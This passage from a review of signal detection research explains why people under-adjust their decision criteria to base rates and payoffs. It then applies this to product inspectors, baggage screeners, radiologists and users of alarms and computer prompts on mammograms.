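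Flatness also can't explain why people stop adjusting where the curve is still steep. In Kantner and colleagues' memory experiment, where the figures were almost impossible to tell apart, people without feedback stopped where moving further would still have gained them about 15 percentage points of accuracy per standard deviation. That is twice the slope at the halfway point of the worked example. Even with feedback, people stopped where the slope was about 12. They may not have had enough trials to learn from experience to go further, but the experimenters had advised them to give the more common answer when unsure.

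The flat peak also doesn't explain why people shift too little rather than too much. Errors in either direction reduce accuracy only slightly, and in the worked example going too far reduces it less. Someone who makes one and a half times the optimal shift is right on 76.9% of trials, compared with 76.0% for someone who makes half of it. Even someone who always says "no" is right on 75%. If only the size of the loss mattered, people would go past the optimum at least as often as they fell short.

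People's criteria end up on the neutral side of the optimum because they start at neutral. Bohil and Maddox had everyone practise at neutral before every session, and Locke's participants began with a full session of equal base rates and payoffs. A person who starts at neutral and stops adjusting too early will always end up short of the optimum. By the same reasoning, someone who had first learned to say "no" almost every time, and then moved to a task with milder base rates, should stop on the far side of the optimum. Higher stakes should bring both people closer to it, because they make the whole payoff curve steeper in money terms. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recommended higher stakes for that reason, and pointed out that an earlier experiment had offered students as much as $10 for a single response.

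## Do people value accuracy, probability and reward differently from the experimenter?

Higher stakes seem to help only a little. In one of Maddox and Bohil's experiments, eight people sorted stimuli into two categories, with three times as much at stake on one category as on the other. In half the sessions, every payoff was six times as large, which made the curve relating expected gain to the decision criterion six times as steep without moving its peak. The larger payoffs reduced people's average distance from the optimal criterion only from 0.58 to 0.51 standard deviations. It should have fallen to about 0.13 if people stopped adjusting once the curve's slope, measured in points, dropped to a fixed level.

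People may have a goal that larger payoffs don't change, such as being right as often as possible. They might also treat three-to-one odds or rewards as less lopsided than they are, or be unsure of the base rate. Their criterion could then suit their own goals or beliefs but shift less than the experimenter considers optimal.

### Being right or earning more

In 1998, Maddox and Bohil proposed that people try to earn as much as they can, as the experimenter asks, but also care about how often they are right. They called this the competition between reward and accuracy, or COBRA. The resulting criterion is a weighted average:

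c = w × accuracy-maximizing criterion + (1 − w) × reward-maximizing criterion

Here w is the weight on accuracy, between 0 and 1. When only the base rates are unequal, the same criterion maximizes both accuracy and reward, so w makes no difference. When only the payoffs are unequal, the accuracy-maximizing criterion is neutral, so any weight on accuracy moves people's criterion towards neutral, and α is 1 − w. COBRA therefore predicts a larger shortfall for payoffs than for base rates even when the two gain curves are identical, and a flat peak cannot explain that difference. Zheng and colleagues found an α of about a third for rewards, which would require a w of about two thirds.

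The table shows how much accuracy people must give up when a correct answer earns three points for one category and one point for the other. The point totals in it are for 120 trials.

| | d′ = 1 | d′ = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, neutral criterion | 69% | 86% |
| Correct answers, reward-maximizing criterion | 61% | 83% |
| Points, neutral criterion | 166 | 206 |
| Points, reward-maximizing criterion | 186 | 212 |

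To earn 20 more points, people have to make about ten more mistakes in the harder task but only about four more in the easier one.

In the dot-sorting experiment by Bohil and Maddox, the median α for payoffs was 0.32 in the harder task and 0.74 in the easier one, whereas a fixed w would give the same α in both. A limit on how much accuracy people will give up fits these results better than a fixed weight. Someone who would give up at most one percentage point of accuracy would have an α of 0.31 in the harder task and 0.57 in the easier one.

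People might instead treat each correct answer as worth a few extra points. A bonus of b points turns payoffs of three and one into 3 + b and 1 + b, which brings their ratio closer to one. To produce an α of a third, b would have to be about 3.5, which is more than the larger reward. A fixed bonus that left people 0.58 standard deviations short of the optimum with the original payoffs would leave them only about 0.25 short when the payoffs were six times as large, because the bonus would be smaller relative to the payoffs. People were still 0.51 short, so if they do value accuracy, they must either value it more when the stakes rise or judge each reward relative to the others on offer.

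### Showing people the ideal observer's answer

Ordinary feedback may encourage people to care about accuracy. After each answer, people see how many points they earned and how many the correct answer would have earned, so every mistake looks like a loss. In the feedback comparison mentioned earlier, Maddox and Bohil replaced the second number with the points the ideal observer earned on that trial. When the participant and the ideal observer made the same mistake, both numbers were zero, so the participant could see that the mistake was part of a good strategy.

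They first tried this with 140 students in a pretend medical diagnosis task. The students saw a patient's test result as the height of a bar and decided which of two diseases the patient had. A correct diagnosis earned three points for one disease and one point for the other. Each student did 360 trials with one kind of feedback and then 120 without any. By the final block, students who had seen the ideal observer's results had significantly better criteria than the others. Over the whole experiment, they earned 90.6% of the ideal observer's points, compared with 88.7% for the others.

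The experiment with sixfold payoffs also compared the two kinds of feedback. Eight people each did 16 sessions, which covered both kinds of feedback at both levels of difficulty. In the harder task, the average criteria imply an α of about 0.14 with ordinary feedback and 0.47 with feedback from the ideal observer. In the easier task, α was about 0.49 with both. COBRA predicts a larger benefit from ideal-observer feedback in the harder task, where the ideal observer gives up more accuracy.

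Ordinary feedback may also be a less clear guide to where the criterion should go, because the same bar height can belong to a patient with either disease, and this might keep people moving their criteria around. Maddox and Bohil compared a model in which feedback changed the weight on accuracy with one in which it changed how much the criterion varied. The accuracy-weight model fitted better for six of the eight people. But for five people, letting feedback affect both improved the fit further, and their criteria varied more under ordinary feedback.

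### Accuracy, matching or equal numbers of answers?

Experiments with unequal payoffs but equal base rates can't show whether people are seeking accuracy. A person who wants to match answers to frequencies, or to give both answers equally often, will be drawn to the same neutral criterion as a person who wants to be accurate. These goals require different criteria only when the base rates are unequal. The table shows the criterion each goal requires when d′ is 1 and the ratio is 3 to 1. Positive numbers are shifts towards the favoured answer.

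| Goal | Unequal base rates | Unequal payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Earn the most | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Be right most often | 1.10 | 0 |
| Match answers to frequencies | 0.48 | 0 |
| Give both answers equally often | −0.27 | 0 |

If feedback from the ideal observer makes people care less about accuracy, it should improve their criteria for payoffs but not for base rates. If it makes them care less about matching or about giving each answer equally often, it should improve both.

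Maddox and Bohil tested this with six people but excluded one who often answered at random or gave the same answer over and over. Each person did 16 sessions, one for each combination of the two kinds of feedback, unequal base rates or payoffs, a d′ of 1 or 2.2, and feedback after every trial or every fifth trial. The table shows how many standard deviations the remaining five people's criteria fell short of the optimum, on average. The optimum is 1.10 standard deviations from neutral in the harder task and 0.50 in the easier one, so a larger shortfall means the average criterion was on the wrong side of neutral.

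| | Base rates, ordinary feedback | Base rates, ideal observer | Payoffs, ordinary feedback | Payoffs, ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ = 1, every trial | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| d′ = 1, every fifth trial | 0.95 | 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.04 |
| d′ = 2.2, every trial | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| d′ = 2.2, every fifth trial | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

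On average, feedback from the ideal observer improved people's criteria for payoffs but not for base rates, as COBRA predicts. The criterion was closer to optimal with this feedback in 75% of individual comparisons for payoffs and 48% for base rates.

The detailed results are less convincing. When the task was hard and people got feedback after every trial, feedback from the ideal observer improved their criteria about as much for base rates as for payoffs, and four of the five people improved in each case. COBRA predicts no improvement for base rates. The overall difference also depends partly on the sessions with feedback every fifth trial. In those sessions people saw only point totals, not which disease each patient had, so when base rates varied they had little chance to learn which disease was more common.

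Another experiment supports COBRA more clearly. Forty people did a single session with base rates of 3 to 1, half with each kind of feedback. Near the end, those with ordinary feedback were 0.37 standard deviations short of the optimum, and those with feedback from the ideal observer 0.36.

Even so, feedback that draws attention to mistakes can't be the main reason people respond so little to rewards. Participants in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues responded just as weakly without any feedback after their answers, so if they were seeking accuracy, they already had that goal when they arrived.

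### Combining accuracy with a flat peak

COBRA alone predicts that people will respond optimally to base rates, but they usually don't. Maddox and Dodd therefore combined it with the flat-peak hypothesis in a hybrid model. In this model, the observer looks for the criterion that earns the most but stops where the slope of the gain curve falls to a certain value. The predicted criterion is a weighted average of this stopping point and the criterion that maximizes accuracy. The flatness of the curve explains the shortfall for base rates, and the weight on accuracy makes the shortfall larger for payoffs.

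Maddox and Bohil fitted versions of this model to each person's data. In an early experiment with eight people and unequal payoffs, they treated each person's data from one block as a case. The flat-peak hypothesis alone fitted best in nine of 16 cases during the first 240 trials, and a hybrid model fitted best in 12 of 16 during the last 240. In the experiment with sixfold payoffs, a hybrid model fitted best for all eight people. The average weight on accuracy was 0.60 with ordinary feedback and 0.46 with feedback from the ideal observer.

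For the experiment in the table above, Maddox and Bohil also built versions of the model in which reward competes with matching or with equal numbers of answers. The accuracy version fitted best for four of the five people, and the matching version fitted best for the fifth. In the accuracy version, the average weight was 0.60 with ordinary feedback and 0.35 with feedback from the ideal observer. With so few people, the overall difference wasn't statistically significant. This version also predicted a smaller shortfall for base rates than people showed.

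The best version accounted for 83% to 92% of each person's answers. This is a weak test, because with a d′ of 2.2 and equal base rates, an observer using a neutral criterion and one using the reward-maximizing criterion would give the same answer on 89% of trials.

A more serious problem is that the weight on accuracy varied with difficulty. In the experiment with sixfold payoffs, it averaged 0.62 in the harder task and 0.44 in the easier one. People may be more willing to sacrifice accuracy when the sacrifice is small. But stopping at a fixed slope doesn't by itself explain why α rises in easier tasks, so the fitted weight may be compensating for a fault in the other half of the model.

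Maddox and Bohil also pointed out that the two criteria might compete on each trial, so that people answer using only one of them instead of an average. A person with an α of a third might then use the neutral criterion on most trials and the optimal one on the rest, much like someone who often ignores the reward cue.

### Distorted odds and rewards

People might also aim for the highest reward but misjudge how much the odds and rewards matter. Economists and psychologists have studied such distortions in choices between gambles. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. They also treat a reward that is twice as large as less than twice as good. A common version uses these formulas:

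weight of probability p = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

value of reward V = V^r

If γ and r are both 1, there is no distortion. When someone compares a probability with its complement, such as 75% with 25%, the denominator of the first formula cancels out, so the ratio of the two weights is the true odds raised to the power γ. With a γ of 0.5, odds of 3 to 1 therefore count as about 1.7 to 1.

Suppose an observer distorts the base rates and payoffs in this way and then uses the evidence correctly. The criterion will be:

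c = (1/d′) × [γ × ln(base-rate ratio) + r × ln(payoff ratio)]

This is the same as the model by Locke and colleagues, with γ as the adjustment fraction for base rates and r as the one for payoffs. Under-adjustment would then be the same distortion people show when choosing between gambles.

However, the values typically found with gambles predict the wrong pattern. In *Suboptimal decision criteria are predicted by subjectively weighted probabilities and rewards*, Ackermann and Landy (2015) took 0.5 for γ and 0.65 for r from earlier research as reasonable starting values. With those values, people would respond more to payoffs than to base rates, but they usually respond more to base rates.

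The prediction also depends on when the distortion happens. An observer might first combine the base rate with the evidence correctly and only then distort the resulting probability. With equal payoffs, the more probable answer would still seem more probable, so there would be no shortfall for base rates. With unequal payoffs, α would be r/γ. The typical values give an α of 1.3, so the observer would shift too far. If γ and r were equal, their effects would cancel out. Herold and Netzer (2022) similarly argue in *Second-best probability weighting* that, in choices generally, probability weighting can compensate for people's other biases.

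Another way to describe the distortion is to say that people's log odds are a compressed version of the true ones:

ln(perceived odds) = γ × ln(true odds) + (1 − γ) × ln(odds at p₀)

Here p₀ is the one probability that people perceive correctly, and they perceive every other probability as closer to it than it is. *Dissecting Bayes*, a study of how people use information from samples, gives the example of someone with a γ of 0.88 and a p₀ of 0.76, who would perceive a probability of 5% as about 8%. If this person perceived base rates the same way, the criterion would move 88% as far as it should when the base rate changed from 25% to 75%. The second term would add only a constant bias towards "yes".

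A distortion of that size is too mild to explain the early observers' shortfall. It may also have little effect on how well people do. *Dissecting Bayes* applies it to a task in which people reach quickly for a target worth 100 points while avoiding an overlapping circle that carries a 100-point penalty. The distortion hardly changes the best place to aim.

### Do people's gambles predict their criteria?

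Ackermann and Landy measured distortions in the same people whose criteria they wanted to explain. They first found how much contrast each person needed to reach a d′ of 0.5 or 1 when detecting a faint striped patch to the left or right of the centre of a screen.

The same people then made 400 choices between two gambles. One offered $50 with a probability of 10%, 18%, 28% or 40%. The other offered a smaller amount with the remaining probability, such as 90% when the chance of winning $50 was 10%. The computer played one of each person's chosen gambles for real money, which encouraged people to choose carefully. Ackermann and Landy estimated γ and r from the choices. They also had to add a parameter that exaggerated the value of the smaller prize, because people chose that gamble more often than the standard formulas could explain.

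Six people did not go on to the final task. One had calculated which gamble paid more on average, two almost always chose the more probable prize, and three usually chose the $50 when the two probabilities were close. Ackermann and Landy had reason to exclude them, because the model could not describe these strategies. But the results therefore apply only to people whose choices fitted prospect theory, and they exclude the person who behaved most like an ideal observer.

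In the final task, the patch was more likely to appear on one side, or a correct answer paid more for one side, or both. People adjusted their criteria too little, as usual. Ackermann and Landy used each person's own weights to calculate the subjective gain from each possible criterion. If distorted weights fully explained the under-adjustment, people would have placed their criteria where this gain peaked, but their criteria were far from that point.

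The slope of the subjective gain curve at the neutral criterion was a better predictor. People shifted further when moving away from neutral would raise subjective gain more. The slope of the true gain curve also predicted their criteria, but less well overall. Ackermann and Landy concluded that people start at neutral, estimate how much they could gain by moving, and move by an amount that depends on that estimate.

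This differs from stopping where the curve flattens, because people respond to the slope where they start, not where they end up. The difference matters when difficulty changes. The table assumes that the odds or payoffs are 3 to 1, and that the shift is proportional to the true slope at neutral and covers half the distance when d′ is 1. The slope is the percentage of the available reward that an observer gains per standard deviation.

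| d′ | Slope at neutral | Shift | Optimal shift | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.3 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 2.16 | 11.1 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

This rule makes α rise as the task gets easier, as it did in Bohil and Maddox's experiment. It also explains why people barely shift when the evidence is almost worthless. In the memory experiment by Kantner and colleagues, the optimal shift was very large, but the slope at neutral was slightly smaller than in the worked example. The rule predicts a shift of about 0.5 there, between the shifts participants made without and with feedback.

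True slopes can't explain why people respond more to base rates than to payoffs, and neither can a flat peak. Subjective slopes could, but only if people compress rewards more than probabilities, and estimates from choices between gambles typically show the reverse. The rule is also incomplete because it doesn't explain why people would use the slope at the neutral criterion to decide how far to shift.

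### When people are unsure of the base rate

A person who has to learn the base rate should not trust a handful of trials. If 5 of the first 20 trials have a signal, the base rate might be 25%, but it might also be 50% and those trials unusual. A sensible learner who began by expecting equal numbers of trials with and without a signal would estimate a rate between the two.

Suppose the learner's initial expectation carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials, ten of them with a signal. Bayes' rule then gives a simple estimate:

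Estimated base rate = (signals seen + 10) / (trials seen + 20)

The table shows what happens if a quarter of the trials have a signal and the learner uses the estimate correctly.

| Trials seen | Estimated base rate | α |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37.5% | 0.46 |
| 60 | 31.3% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 29.2% | 0.81 |
| 600 | 25.8% | 0.96 |

The learner under-adjusts early on but makes no mistake, since 37.5% is the best estimate available after 20 trials. By 600 trials, the shortfall has almost disappeared. Someone would need an initial expectation with the weight of more than 900 trials to have an α of only 0.36 at that point.

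The shortfall could last if people think the base rate might change, because old trials would then be poor evidence of the current rate. Someone who combined the same initial expectation with only the most recent 20 trials would have an α of about 0.46 on a typical trial, however long the session lasted. Norton and colleagues found that people did rely mainly on the last few examples of each category, even when the categories stayed the same.

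Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, though. Healy and Kubovy's participants knew the exact base rate in each block of heights and still shifted their criteria only about a quarter of the optimal amount. Uncertainty about the base rate also cannot explain why the shortfall is larger for payoffs.

In choices between gambles, people seem to give rare events too much weight when they are told the probabilities, but too little when they learn them from experience. *Explaining the description‑experience gap in risky decision‑making* (Haines, Kvam and Turner, 2023) examines learning and memory as causes of this difference. If this difference carried over to detection tasks, people would under-adjust to stated base rates and over-adjust to experienced ones. But in Maddox and Bohil's experiments with bars, people under-adjusted even after hundreds of trials. The less common category made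 up 25% of those trials, which may be too frequent for the difference to appear.

Wismer and Bohil (2017), in *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning*, tested what kind of experience makes people more sensitive to base rates. They had 84 students learn to sort bars into two categories, one of which was three times as common as the other. Half the students guessed the category of each bar and then saw the answer. The others saw the bars and their categories without guessing. After each training trial, everyone had to remember four digits. For some students, this task began immediately, leaving them little time to think about the answer they had just seen. The others had an extra 2.5 seconds. Everyone alternated between blocks of 60 training trials and blocks of 60 test trials without feedback.

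Students who had guessed during training shifted their criteria significantly further than those who had only watched. Interrupting the thinking of the students who guessed made no difference. Both groups saw the same categories in the same proportions, so a learner who was only estimating the base rate should have done equally well either way. Wismer and Bohil concluded that people pick up base rates mainly through implicit learning, which is gradual and does not depend on conscious reasoning. If so, people can know the base rate without fully using it, because the knowledge and the habit of responding develop separately.

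### Is under-adjustment the same as base-rate neglect?

People also underuse base rates in word problems, a tendency that psychologists call base-rate neglect. In an example from Kahneman and Tversky, 85% of a town's taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a hit-and-run accident says the taxi was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the taxi was blue is 41%, because green taxis are much more common, but many people answer 80%.

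Someone who answers 80% has relied on the witness and ignored the base rate, which corresponds to an α of 0. Someone who gave the base rate 36% of its proper weight, as the early observers did, would answer 68%. Someone who gave it three quarters of its proper weight, as people did with the stated odds in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, would answer 52%. Adjusting too little to base rates can therefore look like a milder form of neglect. Wismer and Bohil similarly describe base rates as underused but not entirely neglected.

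The two findings may still have different causes. In a word problem, people may confuse the chance that the witness says "blue" when the taxi is blue with the chance that the taxi is blue when the witness says "blue". That mistake is less likely in a detection task, where people make hundreds of decisions and never have to turn the evidence into a percentage.

A yes-or-no answer also depends only on how much weight people give the base rate compared with the evidence. Suppose someone multiplies the logarithm of the base-rate ratio by b and the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by e before comparing them. With equal payoffs, the adjustment fraction for base rates is:

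α_p = b / e

Someone who gives the base rate half its proper weight has an α of 0.5, and so does someone who gives the evidence twice its proper weight. If people gave both the base rate and the evidence half their proper weight, their criterion would be optimal, but their probability estimates would be too close to 50%. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to ask for probabilities as well as answers.

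Giving the evidence too much weight would reduce the responses to base rates and payoffs by the same factor, so it cannot explain the difference between them. On this account, people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues gave a threefold reward less than half the weight they gave threefold odds, however much weight they gave the dots.

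## How do inspectors, screeners and users of alarms set their criteria?

People who inspect products or screen luggage usually face base rates and payoffs that conflict, because faults and weapons are rare but missing them has serious consequences. If inspectors and screeners respond less to payoffs than to base rates, as most laboratory participants do, they could set their criteria too strictly and miss too many faults and weapons.

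Applied studies have found sluggish beta in several kinds of work. Meyer and Kuchar list a 1969 study by Fox and Haslegrave of industrial inspection at different defect rates, a 1978 study by Mobley and Goldstein of payoffs in reading dental X-rays, Chi and Drury's microchip task, and two studies of people using an automatic aid to find military targets. Chi and Drury set out to test people against the optimal criterion. Meyer and Kuchar give neither an optimum nor an adjustment fraction for the other studies, so their list is better evidence that people shift their criteria than of how far those shifts fall short of the optimum.

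### When targets are rare

The best-known finding about screening work is that searchers miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with displays somewhat like airport X-ray images. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These figures show a shift, but not whether it was too large or too small.

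Fleck and Mitroff's experiment allows a rough comparison with an optimal criterion, though they didn't compute one. Participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds, fruit and vegetables. The table shows the average error rates of the ten who could not change their answers, with the sensitivity and criteria those rates imply.

| Displays with a tool | Misses | False alarms | d′ | Criterion | ln β |
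|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.59 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 0.99 | 3.7 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.37 | 5.1 |

Sensitivity hardly changed, as the theory predicts when only the criterion moves. Between the first row and the last, the odds against a tool rose 49-fold, so ln β should have risen by 3.9. It rose by 2.9, which gives an adjustment fraction of about 0.75. This fraction is uncertain because each false-alarm rate comes from only four to seven errors, but it is close to what Zheng and colleagues found for stated odds. The searchers missed three times as many tools when tools were rare, even though they shifted their criteria less than the base rate warranted.

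Experts also show the effect, including cytologists, who look for abnormal cells in cervical screening. When the share of abnormal images fell from 50% to 2% or 5%, the miss rate rose from 17% to 30% in a group in Boston and from 27% to 42% in a group in South Wales. The two groups judged different images.

For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists had missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but the six missed 12% in the laboratory. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

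The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate, but Evans and colleagues thought motivation was an unlikely explanation, because radiologists should try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. The false-alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), which fits a stricter criterion, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which US airport security officers showed the low-prevalence effect, but gives no miss rates. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but no miss rate at a higher base rate for comparison.

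In a baggage-screening phone game, whose players were not necessarily screeners, people found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An item can therefore be easy to miss because it is rare itself, even if prohibited items as a whole are fairly common.

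### Too strict, or not strict enough?

Adjusting too little to the base rate would, by itself, make people too lenient when targets are rare, yet the usual worry about low prevalence is too many misses, because of the payoffs. Evans and colleagues thought that becoming stricter was probably adaptive in most circumstances, but perhaps not in medical screening, where a miss is worse than a false alarm.

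Suppose 1% of bags contain a weapon, d′ is 2, and being right about a dangerous bag matters 100 times as much as being right about a harmless one. The base rate and the payoffs almost cancel out, so the best criterion is close to neutral, and a screener who uses it misses about 16% of weapons. If the screener instead makes three quarters of the shift for the base rate and a third of the shift for the payoffs, roughly the fractions that Zheng and colleagues found, the criterion will be 0.96 on the strict side of neutral and the screener will miss about 48% of weapons. This screener under-adjusts for both, but more for the payoffs.

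Fleck and Mitroff's searchers fit this description. They shifted their criteria too little between base rates, but at every base rate their criteria were stricter than equal payoffs would justify. When 2% of displays had a tool, their beta was about 170, while the optimum with equal payoffs was 49. They had been told that it was imperative not to miss any "dangerous" items, and weighting misses more heavily than false alarms would make the optimum even lower.

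The radiologists are harder to judge because their payoffs may have differed between the clinic and the laboratory, where no patient's treatment depended on their readings. They might also have brought their clinical habits into the laboratory. If the standard formulas apply, their beta was about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. On a log scale, that increase is 16% of the shift that the drop in base rate from 50% to 1% would require if the payoffs stayed the same.

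At a base rate of 1%, a beta of 1.2 is optimal if missing a cancer is about 80 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. At the clinic's usual rate of 0.3%, missing a cancer would have to be about 270 times as bad. The radiologists were too strict if a missed cancer is worse than that, and too lenient if it is less bad. We cannot tell which from a miss rate of 30% without a value for each error.

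Rewards may partly offset the effect of target rarity. According to the full title of *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, "reward diminishes the low prevalence effect".

Rarity can also make people more lenient. When people classify items one at a time, they sometimes include more borderline cases in a category as clear examples become rarer. Feedback seems to affect whether rarity makes people stricter or more lenient.

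### Searches that end too soon

A searcher can also miss a target by giving up before looking at it. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes a model by Wolfe and Van Wert in which low prevalence makes people demand more evidence before calling an item a target and spend less time searching before saying that nothing is there.

Eye tracking can separate targets that people miss because they never look at them from targets they look at but don't report. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 32 people searched 24 shapes for a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10% of trials. In the ordinary condition, they missed 32% of targets, about 18% without ever looking directly at them and the other 14% despite looking at them. When there was no target, they examined an average of only 16 or 17 of the 24 shapes before saying so. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual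 search performance* cites research in which incomplete searches accounted for more than a third of radiologists' misses.

Giving up a search early can look like a change of criterion. Suppose a searcher with a d′ of 3 uses a neutral criterion, but on a fifth of trials says "no" before reaching the one suspicious item. The hit rate falls from 93% to 75%, and the false-alarm rate from 6.7% to 5.3%. The usual formulas then give a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 0.47, although the searcher's standard for judging an item hasn't changed. The radiologists' d′ also appears to have been lower in the clinic (about 1.4) than in the laboratory (about 1.8), so part of their apparent shift could have come from incomplete searches.

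People may even see a target and still press the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff gave ten other participants a key that reversed their previous answer. When 2% of displays had a tool, they initially missed 27% of the tools, but only 10% after corrections. They got no feedback, so they must have noticed the mistakes themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that many of the misses occurred because people answered too quickly, not because they failed to see the tool.

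That explanation fits fast work better than slow work. Participants took less than three seconds per display on average, and airport screeners take about three to five seconds per bag, but radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the cause.

Mind wandering may be another cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a T among Ls over 1,420 trials. A T appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

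People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. On trials with a target, a statistical model that used only mind wandering explained accuracy better than models that also included prevalence. But the evidence was too weak to rule out a direct effect of prevalence, and Dewis and colleagues concluded that mind wandering and prevalence probably both matter.

There are also reasons to doubt that mind wandering explains most of the effect. The researchers withheld feedback so that people would not blame their errors on mind wandering, but Fleck and Mitroff's participants noticed many of their misses without it. Someone who has just noticed a miss may be more likely to report a lapse of attention. Mind wandering also slowed people's answers when there was no target, whereas low prevalence made them faster.

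### What an alarm should change

Alarms change the odds from one case to the next, so a person needs one criterion after an alarm and a stricter one after silence. Meyer and Kuchar's formulas for the two optimal betas amount to:

Optimal β after an alarm = usual optimal β × (aid's false-alarm rate / aid's hit rate)

Optimal β after silence = usual optimal β × (aid's correct-rejection rate / aid's miss rate)

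On a log scale, the difference between the two depends only on the aid, because the person's eyesight, the base rate and the payoffs cancel out.

Experiments that compared people's criteria with this optimum usually found that people shifted them too little. In 1974, Ingleby had people listen for a sound while a light indicated when one was likely. They changed their criterion with the light, but by less than they should have, except when the light was highly accurate. In 1977, Murrell asked people to find a longer line among 16. They also responded too little to a cue, and benefited only when it showed where the line might be. In Meyer's own experiments with a production task, people gave accurate warnings too little weight but kept responding to worthless ones.

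How much this matters depends on the quality of the aid. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a person with a d′ of 1 when half the cases have a signal and payoffs are equal. The aid has a neutral threshold, and its errors are independent of the person's.

| | Weak aid (d′ = 0.5) | Equal aid (d′ = 1) | Strong aid (d′ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
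| Aid alone | 59.9% | 69.1% | 93.3% |
| Together, half the optimal difference in ln β | 70.2% | 73.1% | 91.5% |
| Together, optimal difference | 70.5% | 74.2% | 93.3% |
| Together, three times the optimal difference | 66.9% | 69.9% | 93.3% |

A weak aid can add little, and someone who trusts it too much will do worse than without it. With a strong aid, the person adds almost nothing even when using optimal criteria, and someone who shifts their criteria only half as far as they should does worse than the aid alone. The combination helps most when the two are about equally good, though the gain is still modest. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a person and an aid with a d′ of 1 each can reach a combined d′ of about 1.3. They could reach 1.41 if the aid also reported the strength of its evidence, which a simple alarm does not.

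In practice the benefit may be even smaller, because people and aids often make the same mistakes. But an aid might save effort or help people keep track of a situation, which these calculations don't include.

### People who set the alarm themselves

Many alarms let users choose how much evidence should trigger them. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people choose well. In the first experiment, 72 engineering students ran a simulated production line. A sensor showed red for a suspected fault and green for an intact product, and the students decided whether to make the product. They had no other evidence, so they should always have followed the light.

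The students set the sensor's threshold before each batch of 40 products and could change it after every ten. Either 15% or 85% of products were faulty. Students lost 120 points for one kind of error and 50 for the other. All of them knew the fault rate and the penalties, and one group got no other information. For each threshold they considered, a second group also saw how often the sensor would correctly identify faulty and intact products. A third group instead saw predictive values, meaning how likely a product was to be faulty after a red or a green light.

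Botzer and colleagues computed the optimal thresholds, and their averages imply the adjustment fractions below. The first group's fractions are approximate because they come from subtracting the other two groups' contributions from the overall averages.

| Information about thresholds | α for base rates | α for payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Hit and false-alarm rates | 0.34 | 0.43 |
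| Predictive values | 1.05 | 0.10 |

Predictive values almost eliminated the shortfall for base rates but did not reduce the shortfall for payoffs. The groups' responses to payoffs did not differ significantly, so the 0.10 is not good evidence that predictive values made those responses worse.

A second experiment, with 57 students, compared a change in base rate with a change in payoffs that called for the same new threshold. With predictive values, students moved the threshold by about 113% of the required amount when the base rate changed and 35% when the payoffs changed. With hit and false-alarm rates, they moved it by about a third of the required amount in both cases.

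Students often said they aimed for about 95% certainty about one kind of case and 85% about the other. When the screen shows predictive values and faults are rare, aiming for 95% certainty about green lights leads people to adjust roughly correctly for the base rate. But the target doesn't depend on the penalty for each kind of mistake. Botzer and colleagues suggested that people found it hard to accept that a good threshold could leave them only moderately certain. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a common standard, so other people might aim for a different number.

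The sensor evaluated the product for the students, who set its threshold directly. Noisy perception and a criterion that varies during a judgement therefore can't explain why the students responded so little to payoffs.

### Computer prompts on mammograms

Patterson and Kunar studied a similar problem using computer prompts that flagged possible cancers. Their 152 participants, who were not medical experts, each read 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer that the researchers had added. The computer flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. The chance of cancer was therefore 18% in a flagged image and about 5% in an unflagged one, compared with 10% overall.

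Participants were more willing to report cancer when they saw a flag. They made more false alarms on flagged images and generally missed more cancers on unflagged ones. An ideal reader would show the same pattern, because the optimal ln β is about 1.4 higher without a flag than with one. Patterson and Kunar called the pattern over-reliance, but they did not compare participants with this optimum or include a condition without prompts, so the pattern alone can't show that people relied on the computer too much.

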